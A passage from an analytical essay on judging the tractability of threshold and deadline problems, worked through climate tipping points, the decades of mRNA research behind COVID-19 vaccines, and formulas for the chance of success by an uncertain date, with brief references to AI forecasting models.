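Researchers who haven't solved a problem know that its threshold is still ahead of them, but nobody would notice when Greenland's ice sheet crossed its threshold. An ice sheet can take thousands of years to melt, so the ice still being there is only weak evidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed. On the triangular belief, there is about a 21% chance that today's 1.37°C is already past it. Even then, further warming would matter, because the ice melts faster the further the temperature rises above the threshold. At the extreme, it could melt in about 1,000 years instead of 10,000.

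Uncertainty about a single threshold makes only the expected damage rise gradually with warming, but having several thresholds makes the actual damage more gradual too. If ten tipping points each caused a tenth of the damage, and their thresholds independently followed the same triangular distribution, the expected damage at 2.0°C would be 70% of the maximum, and the actual damage would usually be between about 55% and 85%.

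The curve can still be steep. In this example the expected damage more than doubles between 1.5°C and 2.0°C, from 32% to 70% of the maximum. The real list has a similar cluster, with six tipping points becoming likely in that half degree and only one more in the next 0.6°C. Counting them equally is crude, because reefs could die within decades while much of the sea-level rise from Greenland would come centuries later. But the count suggests that the risk from tipping points climbs fast in the range the world is about to enter.

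Tipping points can also trigger one another. Melting ice from Greenland, for example, could disturb the Atlantic circulation. Suppose that at some level of warming, two tipping points each have a 30% chance of being crossed on their own, and crossing either one raises the chance of crossing the other to 50%. The expected number crossed rises from 0.6 to 0.72, and the chance of crossing both rises from 9% to 21%. Such links make the curve steeper and the outcome less predictable than if the tipping points were independent.

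In some physical systems, many small thresholds add up to a smooth response. Individual deposits of methane hydrate, a frozen form of methane under the seabed and in permafrost, have tipping points. But the deposits are small and tip at different temperatures, so their combined effect is roughly proportional to the warming, and Armstrong McKay and colleagues leave them out of their list of tipping elements. Coral reefs are different because heat can cross the threshold along the whole Great Barrier Reef at nearly the same time. Arctic summer sea ice was on the original list of tipping elements, but it has no threshold and has shrunk in proportion to cumulative emissions.

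### One coal plant

The climate scientist James Hansen once told a state regulator that "even the emissions from one Iowa coal plant" could push ice sheets past a tipping point. As with the claim about buying a chicken, the plant matters for a threshold if nobody knows how far from that threshold warming will peak.

Suppose the plant would emit 200 million tonnes of CO2 over its life, which adds 0.00009°C, and that warming would otherwise peak at about 1.75°C. On the triangular belief, the chance that the plant makes the difference for Greenland is roughly 1 in 15,000. Hansen was right that it could happen. The expected harm is the loss of the ice sheet divided by 15,000, plus the much more certain harm from slightly hotter weather. (This counts only emissions that raise the peak. If other people would emit less because of the plant, for example under a fixed cap, the effect is smaller.)

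### The case against the term

Kopp and colleagues think "tipping point" has become too vague to be useful. People originally applied it to physical changes that were abrupt, irreversible and self-amplifying. Ice-sheet loss isn't abrupt on a human timescale, and summer sea-ice loss seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying. Researchers have since extended the term to electric cars, food waste and social cohesion.

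Their example of the Atlantic circulation is a stronger objection to the idea of a threshold. In some climate models, the circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions. If the real circulation behaves like this, there is no exact temperature at which it collapses. Better research could then narrow the range only up to a point, and some of the smoothness in the curve would come from the climate itself rather than from our ignorance of it.

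Kopp and colleagues also doubt that tipping points motivate people. In one experiment, researchers gave some members of the public information about gradual climate change and others information about tipping points. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was or in whether they thought action could work. Kopp and colleagues admit that there are few studies of this. They expect floods and heatwaves to create more opportunities for new policy than tipping points do, because people can see floods and heatwaves happening.

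Their argument about targets fits the calculation for Greenland. The estimated ranges for tipping points are too wide to identify any particular temperature as the one to defend. If scientists instead knew that sustained warming above 1.50°C would doom the ice sheets and the reefs, it might be worth an enormous effort to stop at 1.49°C, perhaps even solar geoengineering.

None of this is a reason to leave tipping points out of an estimate of damages. Armstrong McKay and colleagues conclude that even 1.5°C isn't safe, and Kopp and colleagues agree that many of the changes in question are important and worth studying. They disagree mostly about what to call these changes and how to talk about them. A planner who accepted either paper would want to cut emissions to avoid each further tenth of a degree of warming.

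### What doubling the effort would buy

Whether a per-doubling figure makes sense for climate change depends on what it measures. The table shows what a programme achieves by lowering peak warming by 0.1°C from each of three starting points. Its entries for the Atlantic circulation are based on the assumption that the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere in the range.

| | 1.6°C to 1.5°C | 1.8°C to 1.7°C | 2.1°C to 2.0°C |
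|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 avoided, in billion tonnes | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| 1.5°C target without overshoot | Met | Missed | Missed |
| Fall in the chance of tipping, Barents Sea ice | 50 points | None | None |
| Fall in the chance of tipping, Greenland | 8.8 points | 7.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Fall in the chance of tipping, Atlantic circulation | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

A per-doubling figure suits the work of cutting emissions, if "solved" means the share of expected damage avoided. That work consists of thousands of separate projects in power, transport, farming and industry, and each tonne has nearly the same effect on temperature. Suppose doubling the effort would make global emissions start to fall in 2032 instead of 2037. Peak warming would then fall from 1.89°C to 1.79°C, and the chance of losing the Greenland ice sheet would fall by almost 7 percentage points. If the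 doubling brought the decline in emissions forward by only two and a half years, it would achieve about half as much.

The estimate still has to account for time separately. If the same projects were carried out five years later, another 210 billion tonnes would be emitted first, and the fraction solved per doubling doesn't reflect these extra emissions.

The figure fails for goals that really are all-or-nothing. If "solved" means never exceeding 1.5°C, no plausible doubling achieves anything now, and an evaluator using that definition would conclude that climate work had become worthless. The Barents Sea ice is a physical example, if its range is as narrow as it is in the models. Lowering the peak from 1.8°C to 1.7°C does nothing for the ice, but lowering it further to 1.5°C would probably save it. A funder who cared only about that ice would need to know whether the world has any real chance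 of limiting the peak to 1.5°C, which can't be learned from an average over doublings.

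## Decades of vaccine research that paid off in 2020

Climate scientists can estimate when warming will reach a given level, but nobody can estimate when the next pandemic will start. When scientists published the genome of a new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, researchers had been working for decades on the methods behind the first vaccines against it. For most of that time, their work had not led to an approved vaccine.

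### The three main pieces

An mRNA vaccine carries instructions for making one protein of a virus. Cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) trace the inventions that the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines needed.

The first was modified nucleosides. Nucleosides are the units of the mRNA chain, and ordinary laboratory-made mRNA causes strong inflammation in the body. In 2005, after more than a decade of work, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania made mRNA that largely avoided this reaction. By 2008 they had shown that pseudouridine, a variant of one of the four units, also made the mRNA more stable. The German company CureVac left its mRNA unmodified, and its COVID-19 vaccine prevented only about 48% of cases in its main trial.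 The other two vaccines, which used modified mRNA, prevented 95% and 94.1%, according to *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*, a 2026 review. The comparison is imperfect because CureVac used a smaller dose and faced newer variants.

Lipid nanoparticles are tiny balls of fat that protect the mRNA and carry it into cells. They came out of research on fatty bubbles in the 1960s, and Pieter Cullis and his colleagues at the University of British Columbia developed them with Canadian government money. Without such a carrier, most of the mRNA would break down before reaching a cell, so there would probably have been no usable mRNA vaccine.

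The last piece was a stabilised spike. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process, and antibodies work best against its earlier shape. Researchers learned the importance of the earlier shape from another virus, RSV, while studying why a 1966 vaccine against it had failed. They then found that two small changes lock the spike in that shape in MERS, a coronavirus that had been infecting people since 2012. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, by Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020), reports that the locked MERS spike produced a stronger immune response than the natural one, and that the same two changes worked in other coronaviruses. Without them, a COVID-19 vaccine would probably have been weaker but not useless, since the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine used an unlocked spike.

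### From genome to first dose

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Researchers finish designing the locked spike | 1 |
| 15 January | Production of Moderna's vaccine for trials begins | 5 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 66 |
| 29 May | Moderna's second-phase trial begins | 140 |
| 27 July | Final trials of both mRNA vaccines begin | 199 |
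| 8 December | First Pfizer-BioNTech dose outside a trial, in the UK | 333 |
| 11 and 18 December | US regulators authorise the two vaccines | 336 and 343 |

Earlier research saved time mainly before 16 March 2020, when Moderna's vaccine reached its first volunteers. The designers copied the two changes from MERS into the new spike without testing them first. Corbett and colleagues say that producing a protein vaccine for trials typically takes more than a year, while producing an mRNA vaccine takes weeks. That may overstate the gap in an emergency, because Novavax's protein vaccine reached its first volunteers in late May, ten weeks after Moderna's. But if nobody had invented modified nucleosides or lipid nanoparticles by January 2020, inventing them would have taken years.

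Money saved time mainly after 16 March, when the first volunteer received a dose. Vaccine makers usually finish one phase of trials before paying for the next, and wait for good results before mass-producing a vaccine. In 2020 they overlapped these steps. Operation Warp Speed, a US government programme launched in May, paid for trials and factories and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If the vaccines had failed, the government would have lost much of that money. The public got its first doses 267 days after the first volunteer did, whereas developing a vaccine typically takes a decade or more.

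Neither the mRNA research nor the money would have been enough by itself. Even with a finished design, the vaccines would have arrived years later if trials had run at the usual pace. Without the research, the programme could have spent its money only on other kinds of vaccine.

### What the US government spent

Lalani and colleagues listed 205 scientists connected with the key inventions, traced their papers to 2,676 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and judged 34 of those grants to be directly related to the vaccines. After adding other agencies' contracts, they found $31.6 billion of spending from January 2020 to March 2022 and $337 million from 1985 to 2019, only about 1% of the total. About 92% of the pandemic money bought two billion doses, and most of the rest paid for clinical trials.

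The $337 million is a low count because it leaves out spending by companies, foundations and other governments, as well as $5.9 billion in indirectly related NIH grants. Another study, using broader search terms, found that the NIH had spent $943 million on mRNA vaccines before 2020 and $17.2 billion on vaccine technologies of all kinds.

This makes "doubling the effort" hard to define. The pandemic spending amounted to 6.6 doublings if the effort so far was $337 million, but only 1.5 if it was $17.2 billion. To give a meaningful per-doubling figure, an evaluator would first have to decide whether the problem was mRNA vaccines or vaccines in general.

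### How many lives the vaccines saved

The best-known estimate of the lives saved comes from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, by Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022). They fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, to infer how easily the virus was spreading at each point in time, then simulated the same epidemic without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination saved 14.4 million lives between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021 based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths (deaths from all causes above the normal number).

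The model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. But many countries lifted restrictions because people were vaccinated. Without vaccines, they would probably have kept those restrictions, which would have prevented some of the deaths in the model.

Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination*, used simple multiplication instead. For each age group, they calculated

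lives saved = people × share infected without a vaccine × death rate if infected × vaccine effectiveness

and reduced the result for people who had been infected before their first dose. The total is 2.5 million lives up to October 2024, or between 1.4 and 4.0 million when they varied one assumption at a time. (They published the work in a journal in 2025.) Only about 1.1 million of these lives date from before the Omicron variant spread in late 2021. That is a thirteenth of Watson's lower figure for roughly the same period.

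Ioannidis and his colleagues think Watson's team assumed death rates and vaccine effectiveness that were too high. They also assume that without a vaccine, only 20% of the people vaccinated before any infection would have caught the virus by November 2021. They count only the direct protection of vaccinated people, but this explains little of the gap between the two teams' estimates, since direct protection accounted for 79% of the lives saved in Watson's higher estimate.

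Regional studies suggest that the true number of lives saved lies somewhere between these estimates. Ioannidis and colleagues cite one study that found 1.6 million lives saved in 34 European countries and territories up to March 2023, and another that found 1.2 million in Latin America and the Caribbean up to May 2022. Together these come to 2.8 million, more than the 2.5 million that Ioannidis's team estimates for the whole world. But only about 640,000 of the European lives were saved before Omicron, compared with 4.3 million in Watson's lower estimate for a somewhat larger European region. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes a further study, which covered 141 countries.

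The vaccines were an excellent investment by any of these figures. In *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) find that the $79.4 billion in development and delivery costs returned about $60 to $809 per dollar. They use Watson's estimate of 19.8 million deaths averted. If the benefits were scaled down in proportion to Ioannidis's estimate of 1.1 million, the lowest return would still be about $3 per dollar.

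### The cost of a few months' delay

If every dose had arrived three months later, a quarter of the first year's benefit would have been lost, assuming vaccination saved the same number of lives each month. If the number saved each month instead rose steadily from zero as more people got vaccinated, the same delay would have lost 1 − (9/12)², or about 44%. The table uses these two assumptions to set the ends of its range.

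| Delay | Share of first-year benefit lost | Lives lost, from Watson's 19.8 million | Lives lost, from Watson's 14.4 million | Lives lost, from Ioannidis's 1.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8–16% | 1.7–3.2 million | 1.2–2.3 million | 90,000–170,000 |
| 3 months | 25–44% | 5.0–8.7 million | 3.6–6.3 million | 270,000–470,000 |
| 6 months | 50–75% | 9.9–14.9 million | 7.2–10.8 million | 540,000–810,000 |

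The upper ends fit the rollout better, because Watson and colleagues say the vaccines had little impact in early 2021. But governments facing a delay would probably have kept restrictions for longer, which would have reduced deaths but also schooling and income.

Brazil's experience also suggests that delays of months led to more deaths. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* uses hospital and death figures from the first seven months of Brazil's campaign to estimate that vaccination saved more than 58,000 people over 60, and that an earlier start could have saved another 47,000. For Rio de Janeiro, *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* estimates that starting 30 days earlier and vaccinating 25% faster would have prevented about 45% of deaths after the campaign began.

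Partial success was useful in delivering the vaccines, unlike in inventing them, because each additional batch of doses could save more people. Watson and colleagues estimate that bringing every country up to 40% coverage by the end of the first year would have saved about 600,000 more lives and more than doubled the number saved in low-income countries.

### What a per-doubling estimate would have shown in 2015

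Researchers first tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993, and by 2015 companies had begun small human trials against rabies and influenza. No regulator had yet approved an mRNA vaccine, so the research had saved no lives. A foundation evaluating the research in 2015 would have rated its tractability as zero if it expected the next doubling of resources to achieve as much as previous ones.

Waiting for spending to double once more would hardly have helped. On Lalani's narrow count, direct US spending totaled at most $188 million by the end of 2015. By the end of 2019 that total had grown by at least 79%, which is more than four-fifths of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, and there was still no approved vaccine.

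Judging the grants by their stated aims would have been misleading too. The largest, $148 million, went to Moderna in 2016 for a Zika vaccine. The grant hadn't produced an approved vaccine for Zika when the pandemic began, but it had paid for trials and manufacturing capacity at a company that would soon need both.

The foundation could have counted pieces of the technology instead of lives. Modified nucleosides and lipid nanoparticles existed by 2015, and in 2016 researchers mapped the spike of a human coronavirus for the first time. The count would have shown steady progress, but not what the finished technology was worth. The last stage was still uncertain in March 2020, when *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2* warned that mRNA vaccines might take longer than others because none had yet reached the market.

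### Preparing for an emergency without a date

A better estimate would have started with the chance of a pandemic. By 2015, two new coronaviruses had caused serious outbreaks within about a dozen years, though neither spread easily between people. Experts could say that another outbreak was likely, but not when, because the start of a pandemic depends on chance events, such as an infected animal passing a virus to one person.

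Suppose the chance of a pandemic is h per year, whatever has happened before. Being ready in year t₁ instead of year t₂ helps with the next pandemic only if it begins between the two dates. The chance of that is

e^(−h × t₁) − e^(−h × t₂)

With h at 2%, being ready four years from now instead of seven has a 5.4% chance of mattering. If readiness would save a million lives, the three years are worth about 54,000 lives on average. If they cost an extra $200 million, that is about $3,700 per life. (These inputs are only illustrations.)

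Although a pandemic is sudden, this value rises steadily, by just under two percentage points for each year of faster progress, much like the value of speeding up work on a problem with no deadline. The deadline is also soft, because technology that comes too late for one pandemic can still help in the next. But the funder should expect to see no benefit from the money, since there is about a 95% chance that the faster progress makes no difference to the next pandemic.

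Nobody knew which virus to prepare for, either. Besides coronaviruses, Corbett and colleagues count 24 virus families that infect people. Modified nucleosides and lipid nanoparticles can help against many of them, but the locked spike helps only against coronaviruses. If all 25 families were equally likely to cause the next pandemic, the yearly chance of needing the spike would be 0.08%. The two recent coronavirus outbreaks suggested a higher chance. Preparing for other families is divisible work, since each family covered adds some protection even if researchers never cover them all.

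### The hindsight objection

A success picked after the fact is weak evidence that patient research pays off. HIV is the obvious counterexample. Lalani and colleagues cite a study of HIV vaccine development from 2000 to 2019, which met repeated setbacks and cost $15 billion, 80% of it from the US government. That total is about 45 times what the US spent directly on mRNA COVID-19 vaccines before the pandemic, and there is still no HIV vaccine.

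One way to correct for this is to count the cost of the failures as part of the cost of the successes. Suppose the only benefit of the NIH's entire $17.2 billion of vaccine research was that COVID-19 vaccines arrived three months earlier. At the lowest estimate in the table, 270,000 lives saved, the research cost about $64,000 per life. Someone deciding in advance whether to fund the research should also allow for the chance that no pandemic comes. If the chance of a pandemic is 2% a year, the chance of one within twenty years is 33%, which raises the cost to about $190,000 per life. That is still well below $1.3 million, the average global value of a life used in the study CIDRAP describes. Some of the HIV research also helped with the coronavirus vaccines, so the money spent on it wasn't a complete loss.

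A stronger objection to giving mRNA research all the credit is that older methods would still have produced vaccines at around the same time. British regulators authorised the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a harmless virus to deliver the spike gene, on 30 December 2020, only 22 days after the first public Pfizer-BioNTech dose. Chinese companies made vaccines from inactivated coronavirus, a method that dates back many decades. *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity* notes that inactivated vaccines are among the types the World Health Organization has approved against COVID-19.

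But they would have had fewer doses, and often less effective ones. About 92% of fully vaccinated Americans received an mRNA vaccine, and other manufacturers could not have replaced all those doses at once. If losing mRNA had had the same effect as delaying the whole programme by a month, between 90,000 and 3.2 million more people would have died. Earlier research also sped up the Oxford vaccine, whose developers had been testing the same method against MERS in people since 2018.

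Long experience did not guarantee success with mRNA either. CureVac ran the first human trial of an mRNA vaccine against an infectious disease in 2013, but its COVID-19 vaccine did not succeed. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, argues that BioNTech and Moderna developed mRNA vaccines faster than a Japanese company partly because they had spent years on research and trials for other diseases. With so few companies to compare, it's hard to separate the effect of experience from the effects of good choices and luck.

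### Cuts in the United States

In August 2025, US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cancelled nearly $500 million in funding for mRNA vaccine research. Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, calls this a reversal that puts millions of lives at risk. That is more than all the direct US spending Lalani's team found for the 35 years before the pandemic.

In early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine. It later relented, and in June its scientists pointed out shortcomings in the data (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine*). The agency's advisory panel then unanimously supported the vaccine (BioPharma Dive, *Vaccine development*). Meanwhile, staff at the NIH's infectious disease institute, which had provided 85% of the NIH's directly related funding before COVID-19,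 received orders to remove language about pandemic preparedness from its website (CIDRAP, *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*).

Other work on mRNA continues. *Cancer vaccines based on mRNA advance, despite US cuts* (Steenhuysen, 2026) reports that researchers presented more than 130 studies on mRNA cancer vaccines at a cancer conference in June 2026. This research should improve the delivery particles and manufacturing that any mRNA vaccine needs, but it won't produce locked proteins for other virus families.

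If a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year and the cuts delay readiness for the next one by two years, there is about a 4% chance that it starts during the delay. The cuts will therefore most likely look harmless, just as the research looked fruitless in 2019.

### Vaccines in 100 days

The 100 Days Mission aims to have safe and effective vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The leaders of the G7 and G20 support it (CEPI, *The 100 Days Mission*). CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, commissioned an Imperial College London study, which estimated that meeting this goal in 2020 would have prevented 8.3 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, about 4.8 million of them in lower- and middle-income countries (van Elsland, *Imperial modelling shows 100 Days Mission could have saved 8 million lives*).

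That would have put vaccines in use nearly eight months earlier, and each of those months would have saved about 1.1 million lives. Several of Watson's co-authors work in the same Imperial group, so this isn't an independent check on the earlier estimates.

In 2020, designing and making the first trial doses took 66 of the 333 days. Even if researchers had cut that to nothing, the vaccine would have missed a 100-day deadline by 167 days. If this step still takes 66 days, only 34 remain for all the trials. Both mRNA vaccines needed two doses three or four weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus. These waits are an example of serial depth, and more money during the emergency can't remove them.

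Most of the testing would therefore have to happen beforehand. Corbett and colleagues favour developing a vaccine for a typical member of each virus family, as researchers did with MERS. If regulators accepted safety results from that vaccine, developers could swap in the new virus's protein and run much shorter trials. Another option is to stockpile a vaccine that works against many related coronaviruses and use it until a more specific one is ready. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* models stockpiles large enough for 40% to 80% of each country's eligible population. Both plans require governments to pay for vaccines against viruses that may never cause a pandemic.

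## Calculating the chance of success by a date

A funder often knows neither how much work a problem needs nor how much time is left. The formula used earlier for uncertain dates covers both:

chance of success = Σ p(t) × F(R(t))

As before, p(t) is the chance that the deadline comes in t years, R(t) is the total effort by then, and F(R(t)) is the chance that that much effort is enough.

### Two dates and two ranges

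Suppose the deadline in the running example is equally likely to come in 3 years or in 20, and the threshold is log-uniform between 100 and 10,000 units. If people keep adding 20 units a year, the totals by those dates are 160 and 500, and the chance of success is

½ × ln(160/100) / ln(100) + ½ × ln(500/100) / ln(100) = ½ × 10.2% + ½ × 34.9% = 22.6%

The table compares this with a doubled annual budget and a one-year delay. The last column repeats the calculation for someone who knows that the threshold is between 150 and 300 units.

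| | Total by the early deadline | Total by the late deadline | Chance of success, threshold 100–10,000 | Chance of success, threshold 150–300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 160 | 500 | 22.6% | 54.7% |
| Annual effort doubled | 220 | 900 | 32.4% | 77.6% |
| Deadline one year later | 180 | 520 | 24.3% | 63.2% |

With the wide range, the simple figure is 15.1 points per doubling, but doubling annual effort adds only 9.8. As shown earlier, doubling the budget produces 0.46 of a doubling in 3 years and 0.85 in 20. The average is 0.65, and 0.65 × 15.1 = 9.8. The same correction works for the delay, which produces 0.11 of a doubling on average and so adds 1.7 points.

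The correction fails for the narrow range. That range is exactly one doubling wide, so the simple figure is 100 points per doubling. Multiplying by 0.65 gives 65 points, but the true gain is 23. If the deadline is 20 years away, people will pass 300 units without the extra effort, so it makes no difference. The whole gain comes from the early deadline, where the extra effort raises the chance of success from 9% to 55%.

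These differences can reverse a funding decision. Let a unit again cost $1 million and a solution be worth $1 billion. By the simple figure, going from 100 to 200 units costs $100 million and does $151 million of good. But suppose the funder doubles annual effort for three years and then stops. With the wide range, that costs $60 million and does only $47 million of good. With the narrow range, the same $60 million does $230 million of good. (This leaves out any money that others save later.)

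### Which inputs matter

The next table shows how many percentage points 20 extra units a year would add to the chance of success, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption changed | Threshold 100–10,000 | Threshold 150–300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 23.0 |
| Early deadline has a 25% chance | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Early deadline has a 75% chance | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Early deadline comes in 1.5 years instead of 3 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
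| Others spend nothing more | 22.6 | 54.7 |
| Others spend 40 units a year | 6.6 | 17.4 |

The dates hardly matter with the wide range, and the most important input is how much other people will spend. With the narrow range, moving the early deadline by 18 months cuts the gain by four-fifths. Forecasts do move that much. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

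The position of a narrow range matters as much as its width. If the threshold were between 600 and 1,200 units, there would be no chance of meeting the early deadline, even with a doubled budget. Doubling the budget would still add 29 points, all from the late deadline, and a one-year delay would add nothing.

The range of possible thresholds for AI safety is probably wide. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that making AI safe could still be as hard as the Apollo programme. He doubts that it is as hard as the P versus NP problem, but thinks it could come close. Because the threshold is so uncertain, a funder's estimate of what a doubling would achieve shouldn't change much with each new forecast of the date.

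The formula as written also assumes that the threshold and the date are unrelated. Suppose a funder considers the wide and narrow ranges equally likely. If the range that applies doesn't depend on the date, doubling annual effort adds 16.4 points. It adds 29.4 points if the narrow range applies exactly when the deadline is early, but only 3.5 if the narrow range applies exactly when the deadline is late. Some link seems plausible for AI, since researchers can foresee early systems better than late ones. Using a separate F for each date accounts for such a link.

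With a soft deadline, a late solution still counts, but at a reduced value. For example, if the threshold is between 150 and 300 units, people will certainly reach it within ten years. If a late solution keeps 30% of its value, meeting the early deadline adds only the remaining 70%, so the doubled budget is worth 16% of a full solution's value instead of 23%.

Partial success has a similar effect. If an unfinished solution is worth a fifth of a finished one, however much work went into it, every gain shrinks by a fifth. If its value grows with the work done, extra effort achieves something even when the solution isn't finished. Cook and Corlouer list the lack of such intermediate outcomes as a limitation of their model.

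### Ceilings, boundaries and long chains of guesses

If a problem is badly defined, an estimate of the chance of solving it will be unreliable whatever formula is used. The 2025 critique of three-factor estimates mentioned earlier describes several ways this happens.

One is a hard upper limit on what an approach can achieve. According to the critique, for example, no amount of technical research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. If research could prevent at most 60% of the harm, the 9.8 points from a doubled budget would be worth only 5.9. The remedy is to count only the part of the problem the approach can reach, and to lower the problem's importance accordingly.

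Defining a problem more broadly can also make it look better than it is. Suppose a programme vaccinates 100 people, and an evaluator redefines the problem to include 100,000 others in a war zone whom almost nobody can reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, while neglectedness barely changes because hardly anyone was spending money on the others. If the evaluator trusts Kwa's hundredfold range, they will assume that tractability has fallen by a factor of 100 at most. The programme will then look at least ten times better, although the money still goes to the same 100 people.

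Evaluators sometimes estimate the value of solving a broad problem but count only part of the work on it. Better decisions by governments would be enormously valuable, but an evaluator who counts only people with "institutional decision-making" in their job description misses most of the work that contributes to them. A reader of the critique saw the same mistake in claims that very few people work on AI safety, which can leave out work on the reliability of commercial systems. In the running example, someone who overlooked half of a 40-unit annual budget would put the value of 20 extra units a year at 9.8 points instead of 6.6.

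Errors can compound in a long chain of estimates. Suppose an evaluator multiplies six inputs, each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. If they are all in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 64. The critique therefore recommends changing several inputs together, as a consistent optimist or pessimist would, and then checking the answer by a completely different method.

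A single assumption can also largely determine a model's results. The forecast behind *AI 2027* relied on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In one version, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many such doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the modeled task length becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting value. One reader changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035 for AI that outperforms human programmers. Lifland, one of the forecasters, later treated the 10% as uncertain.

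### Estimating a project directly

The critic often prefers to skip the three factors and ask what a specific project would do. Doubling technical work on catastrophic AI risks, for instance, might mean hiring roughly 400 more people and setting up organisations to employ them. An evaluator can then ask what the field achieved last year, how valuable that was, and whether the new people would add as much or perhaps half as much. Picturing one new group of 30 people may be easier still. Another reader considers assessing specific projects strictly better than scoring whole fields, because projects within a field vary so much.

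A direct estimate makes it harder to overlook practical limits, such as the difficulty of hiring and training 400 people within three years. The evaluator still needs the combined formula to convert the extra work into a chance of success, because last year's work on an all-or-nothing problem may have produced no visible value.

### Whether more detail helps

The fuller model replaces one guess with five, and the added complexity could make it less accurate. Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting methods. None of the papers found, on balance, that complexity improved accuracy. In the 25 papers with numerical comparisons, it raised errors by 27% on average. But they count a method as simple if decision-makers can easily understand it, and an average over two dates probably qualifies.

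Extra detail can also make a model's results less certain. In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) explain that adding detail tends to add influential inputs and interactions between them. One of their examples follows nuclear waste as it leaks from a repository and reaches people through their drinking water. The number of influential inputs grows from one to six by the last stage. They conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity that leaves the buffer around the repository, which models can predict much better than the eventual dose to people.

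However, a wider range of results isn't always a fault. Puy and colleagues also looked at irrigation models, where two standard equations for the water a crop loses can give results that differ by a factor of two or more. Choosing one equation makes the answer look more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty. The figure of 15.1 points per doubling also looks precise partly because it leaves out the date.

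Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, replaces a 33-input model with one that has eight inputs. In the larger model, a single input that Kwa thinks nobody can measure well could move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The smaller model supported broadly similar conclusions, and only two of its inputs made much difference. But one reader thought its probability of AI automating 99% of AI research before 2040 was implausibly high.

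A sensible rule is to add an input only if it could change the decision. *Improving the quality of modelling evidence used for tuberculosis policy evaluation* similarly recommends just enough detail to represent what produces the outcome. The threshold and the date belong in the model here because including them showed that a grant that had seemed worth making wasn't. A 40-input model of how a research field grows might not change the decision. Smaller models also leave time to try more scenarios and find conclusions that hold in most of them, an advantage that *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) stresses.

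*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to criticism of *AI 2027*, argues that people who reject an explicit model still act on an implicit one. A funder who declines to model the date and uses the simple figure for a problem with a deadline is likewise assuming that the deadline doesn't matter.

### When the simple figure is good enough

The simple figure works for a quick comparison of well-defined problems of the same kind, such as malaria and diabetes. It can also work for an all-or-nothing problem if the range of possible thresholds covers many doublings and the likely totals fall well inside it. With a deadline, the evaluator should first multiply the figure by the number of doublings the extra money buys. An error of 50% won't change the ranking if one problem scores thirty times higher than another.

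Even a complicated model can produce roughly logarithmic returns over part of its range. Cook and Corlouer ran theirs with different amounts of starting money and left the other inputs alone. Dividing the change in the chance of success (which they discount for time) by the number of doublings gives the following:

| Starting money | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|
| $4 million to $40 million | 0.4 |
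| $40 million to $400 million | 1.4 |
| $400 million to $2 billion | 5.5 |
| $2 billion to $4 billion | 9.8 |
| $4 billion to $40 billion | 10.6 |

"10 points per doubling" would summarize a model with around 40 inputs very well between $2 billion and $40 billion. Below $400 million, it would be too high by a factor of seven or more, because the S-curve is flat there.

### What an estimate should state

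*How is model-related uncertainty quantified and reported in different disciplines?* (2022) found that researchers often based their conclusions on single best estimates even when they had reported the uncertainty earlier in the same paper. Readers can check an estimate of tractability much more easily if it comes with four things:

- **The threshold range.** This includes how likely each part of the range is, and the chance that no amount of effort would be enough.
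- **The date range.** The estimate should give probabilities for early and late deadlines, and say whether an early one would also make the problem easier or harder.
- **Expected effort by others.** This means all relevant work up to each date, including work that people will start later, and how it would respond to the extra money.
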